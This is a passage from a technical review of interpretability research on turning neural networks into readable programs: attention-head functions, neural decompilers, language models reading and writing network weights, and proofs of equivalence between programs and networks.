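| TinyLlama-1.1B | 28% | 67% | 0.1% |

The last column corresponds to six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama. Randomly shuffling the functions among the heads would still match about one head per model with its own function. So in TinyLlama, giving the language model a head's attention patterns did not help it write the best function for that head.

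Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that some functions are general enough to describe many heads. The low scores of functions on the heads they were written for suggest that the language model also often misread the patterns it saw. In practice, the method builds a catalogue of plausible patterns and then searches it for a match to each head. A function found this way can still be correct, but the evidence for it is its overlap score rather than how it was written.

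### The replacement experiment

A function can have a high overlap score and still miss the useful part of a head's attention. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token and 10% on the name of the person the sentence is about. A function that always attends to the first token scores 0.9/1.1, or 82%, even if the name is the only useful information the head retrieves.

Hayes and colleagues therefore tested the functions inside the models. They replaced the matrix A with the function's output while the model was running, starting with the highest-scoring heads, and measured the percentage increase in perplexity over the original model. Perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average when a quarter of the heads were replaced. This means the model gave each correct next token about 14% less probability on average (a geometric mean).

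Replacing a head with a function raised perplexity less when the pair had a higher overlap score, with a rank correlation above 0.9 across pairs in every model. This is good evidence that the score measures something the models depend on, at least on simple stories like those used to write the functions.

Hayes and colleagues also gave the altered models six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. They report no significant loss of accuracy with up to 30–40% of heads replaced, and conclude that the functions almost completely capture what those heads do. But each test had only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and losses of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

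### Would deleting the heads do as well?

The small loss supports the functions only if the model depends on the heads they replace. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier pruning research, which found that language models can work without many of their heads. If a head hardly matters, replacing it may do little harm even when the function is wrong.

A substantial fraction of GPT-2's attention heads are best described by functions that attend mainly to the first token. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, so the first token may serve as a place to put unneeded weight. Hayes and colleagues warn that these heads can behave differently on particular tokens. If so, those exceptions could be the interesting part of a head's behavior, and they are what a simple function is most likely to miss.

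Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring functions are simple. Some models improved on the multiple-choice tests after a few replacements, which the researchers say may resemble the effect of pruning. But they set out to explain every head, including those the model can do without, because earlier research found that such heads can capture features that predict how a model generalizes.

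In ablations, the chosen functions did much better than the alternatives. Replacing 5% of heads with a simple positional pattern raised TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000%. Another ablation replaced each head with a random function from a different category, such as a grammatical function for a head that attends to the first token. With a quarter of the heads replaced this way, TinyLlama scored about what guessing would give on both SciQ, a science test with four options per question (25.5%), and PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two (48.0%).

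These ablations show that a head's attention pattern matters if the head stays in the model. But a head with the wrong pattern can do more damage than no head at all, because it adds irrelevant information to the residual stream. Comparing the function with deleting the head is therefore a better test of whether the function has reproduced something useful.

### What the functions leave out

Hayes and colleagues replace only a head's attention pattern A, so even a perfect function would explain only half of the head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that the value vectors and the output matrix determine what the head adds to the residual stream. Two heads that both attend to the previous token would have the same function, even if one copied the token's identity and the other its part of speech.

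The function also computes A directly from the text, whereas the head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, which in later layers contains the outputs of earlier ones. If someone deleted an earlier head that this one relies on, the real pattern could change, but the function would return the same matrix. The functions that use grammar also rely on spaCy, whose usual English parser is itself a trained neural network. Their code may be short and readable, but part of the computation happens in another network that nobody has explained.

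So the match is behavioural, although it applies to a component inside the network and not just to the final output. The replacement experiment also shows that the rest of the model can often work with the function's pattern, but it does not test the steps inside the function.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) starts from the weights instead. Its rules have forms such as "Vancouver … speaks → English", where an earlier token and the current one together make an output more likely. In the first layer, each input vector belongs to a single token, so one can read the query-key part of a rule directly from the head's matrices. In later layers, the inputs include the outputs of feed-forward layers, and leaving these out makes the rules incomplete.

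### Neurons and features

The idea of explaining single components with small programs predates this work. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas searched for logical combinations of concepts that closely match when a neuron is active. These combinations describe a neuron more precisely than a single label can.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a structured language for describing features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Its basic elements are exact tokens, forms of a word and categories of meaning, and an expression can restrict any of them to a context. These descriptions were as accurate as ones in ordinary prose and more concise. Unlike Python functions, these expressions can't run by themselves, because something has to decide which words belong to a category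 of meaning.

In *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried replacing part of a model with explanations in prose. They first approximated one feed-forward layer with a wider layer in which few neurons are active at a time. A language model then predicted each neuron's activity from a written explanation of that neuron. Using these predictions did damage statistically similar to setting the layer's whole output to zero. Zeroing the output is the right baseline, and by that standard the explanations contributed almost nothing. Feed-forward layers may be harder to describe than attention patterns, though, so this result doesn't show that code explains more than prose.

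### From single heads to a whole circuit

Explaining how components work together is harder. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents write and run Python code to observe each part of a circuit that researchers have already located. The agents use the code only to investigate, and they explain each part's role in words.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) put programs into a circuit and required exact agreement. The task was to choose the quotation mark that closes a string, as in one of the sparse circuits that Gao and colleagues studied. Somani prepared a model without layer norms, the size of GPT-2 small, selected a circuit with two attention heads, and replaced the heads' attention patterns with programs that refer only to token identities and positions.

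At first Somani retrained the whole model with the programs installed. It eventually got every prompt right, but removing both programs did not change its answers. The model from before the programs were installed still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98%) correctly with both heads deleted, so it already had another way to get the answer. The same could happen in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, where a program might seem to work in place of a head because other heads make up for its loss.

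Somani then froze all the other weights and adjusted how the two programmed heads read and write information. One of the heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit consists of the token vectors, the first feed-forward layer and one programmed head, whose output determines the choice of quotation mark. Somani proved by exact arithmetic that this circuit is right on all 1,280 prompts, and that removing any of its three connections makes it wrong on 640 of them.

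The proof applies only to the modified model and those prompts. Somani found that the circuit fails on an input outside that set, and does not claim that the original head followed the program. Choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket is almost the same task with different symbols, but the only circuit for it that passed the final test on new prompts kept all 144 of the model's heads.

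## Language models that read weights and write the program

A language model wrote the Python functions for attention heads after seeing what each head did on sample sentences. A model could instead start from the weights, which determine what a network does on every input, including untested ones. Researchers first trained special models to translate weights into code. In autumn 2026 they found that general-purpose language models can do some of this without special training.

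### Decompilers trained on compiled networks

A model that learns to translate weights into code needs many networks whose programs are known. Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, can supply them. A script generates a random RASP program, Tracr compiles it, and the weights and the program form one training pair. In 2023, Langosco and colleagues used a model to generate RASP code from compiled networks, as Atkinson (2024) recounts in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*.

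Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a decompiler on about 533,000 such pairs, with programs of 5 to 12 lines. The decompiler takes in the weight matrices one by one and writes the program piece by piece. On 1,000 new programs, 91% of its outputs compiled and 73% computed the same function as the original, but only 26% were identical to it. Some of the differences are trivial. For example, one program took the absolute value of a count where the other replaced negative values with zero, and these give the same result because a count is never negative.

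The 73% is easier to reach because many of the random programs behave alike. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had an exact duplicate. A decompiler can therefore often write a program with the right behaviour without recovering the steps that Tracr compiled.

Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, tried to get closer to ordinary networks and trained decompilers for three kinds:

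- **Compiled** networks come straight from Tracr.
- **Compressed** networks keep Tracr's weights but squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned matrix, so that variables overlap.
- **Trained** networks start from random weights and learn to reproduce the output of every block of a compiled network.

| Networks | Program tokens correct | Programs at least 90% correct | Programs entirely correct |
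|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 73.04% | 13.27% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 66.38% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained | 60.18% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The first column understates the decline. Many tokens are probably easy to guess from the way the random programs are built, since even for trained networks the decompiler got at least half the tokens right in 89% of cases. But the score can also understate the decompiler's accuracy. If the decompiler leaves out one line, all the later lines move up and count as wrong. The decompiler often left out an element-wise operation that Tracr had placed in the same feed-forward layer as another operation.

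Some of the decline across the three rows may also come from having less training data, since Baker had roughly 900,000 compiled networks, 150,000 compressed ones and 71,000 trained ones. Baker's decompiler predicted all the tokens of a program at once, which is probably part of why it scored lower on whole programs than Thurnherr and Riesen's.

Compiled weights are an easy case because variables don't overlap, most of the weights are zero, and Tracr follows fixed rules. Baker points out that one could write an ordinary program to reverse the compiler, but it would work only on Tracr's output. Even Baker's trained networks were trained to imitate a compiled network block by block, so they performed the same steps in the same order, whereas ordinary training provides no such network to imitate.

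A trained network also has many equivalent versions, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's behaviour. A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent arrangements. Atkinson trained a model to read the weights of image classifiers and name the class that each one recognizes. With rearranged copies of the classifiers added to the training data, the right class was among the model's top ten guesses in 86% of cases, up from 47%.

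Atkinson then rearranged the neurons without moving their outgoing weights to match, which scrambles what a classifier does. The model's guesses got worse but were still much better than chance when one layer was scrambled. So the model relied partly on general statistics of the weights, not only on what the classifier computes.

This approach can need a lot of data, even for a simple task. In one experiment, small recurrent networks had each learned to accept either all strings of a's or only those of even length, and a model had to tell from a network's weights which language it had learned. The model needed more than 100,000 example networks to do this. The query method of Weiss and colleagues extracts an automaton for languages this simple from a single network, usually within seconds.

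The decompiler's size is another obstacle. Thurnherr and Riesen's best decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile. At that ratio, a decompiler for GPT-2 small would need more than 100 billion parameters.

### Simulating a network from its weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) asked whether a language model can learn to follow a network's calculation. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on the weights of one-layer transformers that assign four-token sequences to ten classes. Qwen received each row of a weight matrix as a token, with a marker for the matrix it came from. It was given a different transformer at every training step, so it could not memorize the answers.

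The language model first learned to multiply a matrix by a vector. Its accuracy stayed near chance (10%) for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. But when it had to compute a whole feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stopped rising at 45%.

This happened because the language model had learned a shortcut. It read h, the input to the feed-forward block, from its own input and had not learned to use the weight matrices. A feed-forward block adds its result to h, so its output is h + mlp(h), and a classifier that sees only h, without the feed-forward weights, is right 45.1% of the time.

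Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into five calls to the language model, one for each matrix multiplication. Ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions and the normalization between calls. With this setup and training that progressed from synthetic to real networks, accuracy on new transformers reached 99.0%.

Here the language model simulates the network instead of extracting a program from it. It outputs a class label, and a computer could do the same multiplications exactly without a language model. The useful finding is that the language model could read the numbers but could not chain the operations by itself. A model that can write and run code could use code to chain them.

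### Writing networks from a plan

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text, with no tools. Astra answered with 99% confidence that the game was Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. It also wrote the weights of small networks that outplayed networks trained for 100 million steps with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error.

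The evidence in the post is uneven. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) credits the researchers with releasing complete logs but notes that some of the eight experiments cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated the main experiments in three days. They had Astra write three Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the MIT post. They also invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's networks for these versions averaged 515, while its standard network scored almost nothing on them. Astra had therefore worked from the rules it was given rather than copying a network from its training data.

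The comparison with PPO is less impressive than it looks. The MIT post's PPO network scored 25 after 500 million steps, but Goworek and colleagues cite a tuned PPO that scored about 679, though perhaps under different conditions.

They also asked several models for a Breakout strategy in two forms, as a Python program and as network weights:

| Model | Released | Score of its program | Average score of its networks |
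|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 78.7 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626.1 | 112.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 695.7 | 456.9 |

Each program score comes from a single attempt. Claude Opus 5.5's average includes two attempts that ran out of space before producing any weights and counted as zero. Its one finished network scored 336. Every model did better with code than with weights, and Claude Opus 5 could already write a strong program when its network was still weak. Goworek and colleagues conclude that the models first work out a strategy and then translate it into weights.

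This works less well for tasks without a short program. Astra's networks for recognizing handwritten digits were 49.6% accurate. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0% accuracy, and training the same architecture gives 96.7%.

For exact rules, the translation can be good enough to prove correct. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process as close to compilation. They collected 15 networks that Claude models had written from plain-language descriptions, and proved that 12 of them meet their specification on every input of a stated kind. One of the 12, which computes the day of the week, first needed one number changed. The model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every answer wrong by one day.

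### Decompiling the Breakout network

If Astra's Breakout network is a translated program, someone should be able to translate it back. Goworek and colleagues gave this task to two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other Astra, in separate folders. Each agent had the network's weights and architecture, the game's rules and source code, and a description of the inputs and outputs. The agents were allowed to analyse the weights with Python, but were told not to run the network or any of its layers, or simulate the game. Nothing technically prevented them from doing so, but another agent later checked that neither had broken these instructions.

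| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time | about 6 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Tokens written | 37,000 | 9,000 |
| Same move as the network | all 49,189 game states | all 49,189 game states |
| Average score over 1,000 games | 502.9 | 502.9 |

The network's average was also 502.9. Besides the agreement on moves, there is some evidence that the programs follow the same steps as the network. Both agents reported that two units track which way the ball is moving, that four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls, and that the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Astra had described the same design when it wrote the network. Neither agent found any connection to the bricks, so their positions don't affect the network's moves. Goworek and colleagues don't report changing any of these units to check that the moves change as the programs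 predict.

Two further tests make it unlikely that the agents guessed a sensible strategy from the rules of the game. In one, the agents received no information about the game, and their programs still reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation. Both agents worked out that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid, and Claude Opus 5.5 also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle. Working without information about the game took more tokens, about 46,000 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21,000 for Astra.

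In the other test, they decompiled three Breakout networks, each written by a different model or model version from their own. The networks scored 336, 14 and 1. The programs matched them in every game state tested, including their mistakes. A strategy guessed from the rules would have played better than the two weak networks.

The weights show why the task was so easy. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and the network uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The nonzero weights are also large, with a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are nonzero, their median size is 0.08, and the largest is below 9.

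Large weights turn units into switches. Suppose a unit applies the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and one of its inputs changes from 0 to 1 while the others are 0. The unit's output starts at 0.50:

| Weight on the input | New output |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

An "if" statement exactly describes a unit with a weight of 1,000, but at a weight of 0.08 the input changes the output only slightly, and the result depends on everything else that reaches the unit. The units that choose the move in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000, and the extracted programs match the network even on boards that can't occur in the game. In Claude Opus 5.5's network, the corresponding weights are 3 or −3, and the rules are exact only for boards that can occur.

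A written network doesn't have to be sparse, though. One of the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved correct checks 16-digit card numbers, and about two thirds of its 31,298 weights are nonzero. Its weights are regular enough that a calculation over 145 internal states covered all 10¹⁶ possible inputs. Written networks all follow a plan that someone can recover, while training doesn't start from a plan.

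### Reading networks that were trained

Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly from the weights in all 12 attempts on the four networks from the MIT post. When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers depended on the weights.

A person can do the same with a simple picture. The game board is a 10 × 10 grid with five labelled channels, such as "agent" and "obstacles", and the first layer has 32 units. The connections from the board to this layer account for 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) uses three lines of Python to plot how strongly each cell of the board affects the first layer. The plot shows the paddle as a horizontal line at the bottom for Breakout and the maze for Pac-Man. The picture forms because training never changes the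 weights from a cell where nothing appears, so they keep their small starting values.

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra reads more than this picture. They trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT post and asked Astra about each one three times, without giving it tools.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | The nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the name of the game | The "do nothing" action hits the mole |
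| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | The spaceship fires the hazards |
| A shooter moves along the middle row | The single row and, in one attempt of three, that "up" and "down" fire shots | A missed shot comes back from the other side of the screen |

Astra identified the layout accurately. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for a shorter time, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it mistakenly inferred that the agent collects moles by stepping on them, and it misidentified the asteroid game as Frogger every time.

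Some of what Astra missed may not be in the networks. A game-playing network receives a board and returns a move. To dodge a shot, it needs the shot's position but not who fired it, and a program that makes the same moves wouldn't contain the shooter's identity either. The mistake about hitting moles is more serious, because the network does compute when to choose that action, and Astra misidentified it as one the agent avoids.

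Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar gap with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as text and had no tools. One network classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset with four vehicle classes and six animal classes. Ahmed renumbered the network's outputs so that the vehicle classes moved from 0, 1, 8 and 9 to 2, 4, 5 and 7.

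Claude Opus 5.5 correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together. But it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it mistook "automobile" and "truck" for "deer" and "horse". It also described a 99.57% accurate classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs, and named the output for trees "frog".

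In both cases, the language model found real patterns in the last layer and supplied their meanings from memory. By its own account, it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. In the satellite network, it estimated the effects of some features from 10 to 18 of the 78 hidden units. Ahmed ran most tests only once and acknowledges that tracing 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader.

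The lack of tools also makes it harder to compare written and trained networks. The agents that decompiled Astra's network could use Python and were asked to write a program, whereas Astra read the trained networks without Python and was asked to describe the game. Goworek and colleagues report no attempt to turn a trained network into code. The dense, small weights of trained networks would probably make this much harder, but these experiments don't show how far the same agents would get with a PPO-trained Breakout network and the same tools.

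*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026, suggests that tools help language models read weights. Agents could analyse a network's weights with Python but could not run the network. On ten reading tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744, though GPT-6.1-sol had only one run per task. The tasks included naming the environment in which a network had trained, finding the induction heads in a transformer, and identifying the concept that further training had taught a model. These tasks require more than a picture of the first layer, but their answers are names and locations rather than programs.

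## Testing whether program and network give the same outputs

The simplest test of an extracted program is to run it and the network on the same inputs and count the disagreements. Goworek and colleagues compared the Breakout network with the programs decompiled from it and found no disagreements in 49,189 game states. Such a result gives an upper bound on how often the two disagree, but only for inputs like the ones tested. Trying unfamiliar inputs is a harder test, and a proof can show that the two agree on every input in a stated set.

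### Random samples

Suppose that the program and the network disagree on a fraction p of all inputs. If we draw n inputs independently, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. After n tests without a disagreement, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n. For the Breakout programs this gives

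3/49,189 ≈ 0.00006

or 6 in 100,000. A single disagreement would have raised the limit to about 4.7/n.

The formula assumes independent draws, but successive states of one game look very similar. If the 49,189 states had come from only 50 games, and the program failed only in unusual games, the test would amount to 50 draws. The limit would then be 3/50, or 6% of games.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. For example, testing the email network on random strings could have given a low disagreement rate and still missed the network's errors, because random strings almost never trigger them.

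Finally, the test inputs must be separate from those used to choose the program. Somani searched a model the size of GPT-2 small for a small circuit that picks the right closing bracket. One circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, which by the formula would mean an error rate below 1.2%. On 256 new prompts, it missed nine, or 3.5%. Somani then added these new prompts to the selection set and tested the next circuit on 256 fresh prompts, of which it missed one.

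A program can pass 100 tests and still be wrong. *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford student project by Tey and Jiang, trained language models to write Python programs from examples of inputs and outputs, and scored each program on 100 cases. For a program that turns marks into grades, the models tended to find the right structure but the wrong thresholds, such as giving an A from 90 instead of 93. If marks were whole numbers from 0 to 100, all equally likely, that mistake would affect three of the 101 possible marks, and 100 random tests would miss it about 5% of the time. Testing every mark around the boundary would catch it.

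Tey and Jiang also trained an agent to choose its own test inputs. It learned to try boundary cases such as 0, −1 and empty lists more often, and the average score of its programs rose from 28% to 61%.

### Unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how a simplified version of a network behaves on new kinds of data. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The task was to name the closing bracket that matches an opening one at least ten positions back. The first layer seems to compute the nesting depth, and the second uses it to find the latest bracket that is still open. These networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

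The researchers then simplified the queries and keys of the second layer, using 1,000 training strings to decide what to keep. One method kept only the directions in which the vectors vary most. The other replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster, much as automaton extraction does with hidden states. With only four directions, the simplified version reproduced nearly 100% of the network's predictions on familiar arrangements. It deviated considerably on new arrangements, even though the network still did well on them. The directions of greatest variation seem to record coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which often suffice for familiar strings.

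A third simplification, which needs no data, makes the second layer's head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. This version matched the network everywhere except on the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate.

The same thing happened, less consistently, with four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but about equally well on Java with deeper nesting. The largest gap came from an attention head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

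These stand-ins are networks with one simplified part, not programs that a person could read. Friedman and colleagues also think more varied data might reduce some of the gaps. But most extraction methods likewise use a sample of inputs to decide what to keep, and the programs that Huang and colleagues decompiled using only short strings failed in a similar way on longer strings.

As with the dark matter formula, a program that is right where the network is wrong describes that network less accurately. If a network closes 75% of deeply nested brackets correctly and the extracted program closes all of them correctly, the two disagree on a quarter of these inputs, and the program predicts none of the network's mistakes.

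Some questions have no right answer, so the program can only be judged by how often it agrees with the model. Tey and Jiang asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick its favourite of two numbers. Their extracted program returns the second number, and it agreed with the model 72% of the time. Another program reproduced 87% of the model's advice on whether to buy a house, given its cost, size and distance from a school. That score is less impressive if the model rarely recommends buying, because a program that always answers "no" would then score well too.

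### Correct for the task, or equal to the network

Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the MIPS adder is correct. The proof covers only whether the Python program adds correctly, so it would still be valid if the network made mistakes.

MIPS requires a network to get all 65,536 samples in a batch right, but a network that passes could still have an error rate of up to 4.6 in 100,000. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so the network could be wrong on about 48 of them. Running the network on every pair takes little compute, and if it gets them all right, its outputs must match those of the program proven correct.

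For most networks, nobody knows the correct answer for every input, so one has to prove directly that the program and the network give the same outputs. For someone interested in the network, such a proof is more useful than a proof of correctness, because anything later proved about the program's outputs also holds for the network.

### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that no such values exist. Bounded equivalence checking uses a solver to search a limited domain for an input that makes the program and the network give different outputs.

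Take a tiny network that computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

on two bits, and suppose someone proposes "x₁ or x₂" as the program. The solver splits each ReLU into two cases, depending on whether its input is negative. When x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, the network's output simplifies to 2 − (x₁ + x₂). With both bits equal to 1, this is 0, while "or" gives 1, so the solver returns (1, 1) as a counterexample. If the proposed program is XOR, no case contains a disagreement, and the solver has proved the two equal.

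*Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), a personal project by Neel Somani with a public GitHub repository of the same name, applies this to circuits from the sparse language models of Gao and colleagues:

1. Start with a small pruned circuit, such as the one that closes quotation marks.
2. Train a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, to match the circuit on short sequences from a small alphabet, typically five to ten symbols long.
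3. Search for a Python program built from parts such as counters, toggles and small state machines.
4. Ask the solver for an input on which the program and the surrogate differ.

The surrogate is there because attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. Without it, the solver would have to handle products of unknowns, which are much harder than the linear pieces of a ReLU network.

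For both tasks that Somani reports, the program agreed with all the examples used to find it. For bracket counting, the solver proved that the program equals the surrogate throughout the domain. For quotation marks, it found a three-symbol counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The circuit and the surrogate closed the string with a single quotation mark, and the program closed it with a double one. The program's answer looks correct, since the only quotation mark in the input is double. The solver still rejected the program, which is the right result when the goal is to describe the circuit.

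The solver compares the program with the surrogate, not with the circuit, so its proof applies to the circuit only if the surrogate matches the circuit on every input in the domain. One can check this by running both on all those inputs, but one could then also run the program on them and compare it with the circuit directly, without a solver. The solver therefore adds little when the goal is only to check agreement on a finite list of inputs. If the domain is too large to test every input, one must again rely on samples to check that the surrogate matches the circuit.

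The pruned circuit may also differ from the full model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* presents algorithms for finding circuits that provably agree with the model across a continuous region of inputs, which no list of tests could cover. Somani's later quotation-mark circuit has a similar guarantee that, on each of its 1,280 prompts, changing every entry of the final vector by up to 0.01 does not change the answer. The proof needs no surrogate, but it uses exact fractions, whereas the model uses rounded numbers. Somani measured the resulting difference in the scores for the two quotation marks and found it to be at most about 0.00000001.

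### Limits on any equivalence checker

A computer can check in polynomial time whether two deterministic finite automata are equivalent, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes. It runs both machines on the same symbols and records which pairs of states they reach. Machines with m and n states have at most m × n such pairs. A recurrent network has no such limit on its number of states if its numbers can have any number of digits.

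Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks that assign probabilities to strings. Their main results depend on the conditions:

| Question | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it equal a given automaton on all strings? | One ReLU layer, unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Does it equal the automaton on strings up to length m? | One ReLU layer, unlimited precision | EXP-hard |
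| Does any string's probability differ by more than c? | Any computable activation function, probabilities that sum to 1 | Decidable |
| Does any string up to a given length differ by more than c? | Any computable activation function, probabilities that sum to 1 | NP-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The proof uses an earlier result that such a network can simulate any computer program, storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden state. One unit stays at 0 while the simulated program runs and becomes 1 when it stops. While the unit is 0, the network gives the alphabet's only symbol, "a", and "end of string" a probability of 1/2 each. When the unit becomes 1, the probability of "a" rises to 2/3. A one-state automaton that always gives each a probability of 1/2 is therefore equivalent to the network exactly when the simulated program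 never stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. For the same reason, no algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata in general.

The EXP-hard result is less severe than it sounds because it measures running time against the number of binary digits in the length limit m, which is only 20 when m is one million.

The third question is decidable. An algorithm can go through the strings in order until those it has covered account for at least 1 − c of the total probability under both the network and the automaton. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c under both, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. However, this could take extremely long, and Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a ReLU network's probabilities sum to 1.

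The NP-hardness result also holds for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with very low precision. But in that proof, the network's output doesn't depend on its input. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow many paths for the same string. The proof therefore doesn't show that comparing a network with a deterministic automaton, the kind L* produces, is also NP-hard.

A network on a real computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many hidden states and the undecidability result doesn't apply to it. This helps little in practice, since 50 units with 32 bits each allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states. However, these theorems concern the worst case among all possible networks, so they don't rule out proofs about a particular one.

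### Shorter proofs from better understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved that a network is right on at least a certain fraction of all inputs, which is a weaker claim than full equality. They also measured how much shorter the proof becomes when it uses an explanation of how the network works.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53% of the attention, more than the three 49s combined.

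A proof here is a calculation on the weights that can never overestimate the accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the calculation assumes the worst. These are averages over the 151 networks, whose true accuracy is 99.92%:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
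| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof works because attention takes an average. If the network is right when all the smaller numbers, except the last number in the input, are replaced by copies of any one of them, it is also right for the original mixture. This makes the proof about four million times shorter but lowers the accuracy it guarantees by 4.6 percentage points. The next step makes the proof only 16 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

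The refinement in the last two rows shows how understanding a network helps tighten the proof's bound. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 and −10, for a total of −10, as if y could be 0 and 10 at once. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can include it in the first calculation and avoid most of this error.

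The correct program for this task is `max`, so the proven accuracy is also a proven rate of agreement between the network and that program. The method also allows other scores, so one could use it to prove how often a network agrees with an extracted program that makes mistakes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge explanations from any source, treating a tight bound as a sign of accuracy and a short proof as a sign of simplicity.

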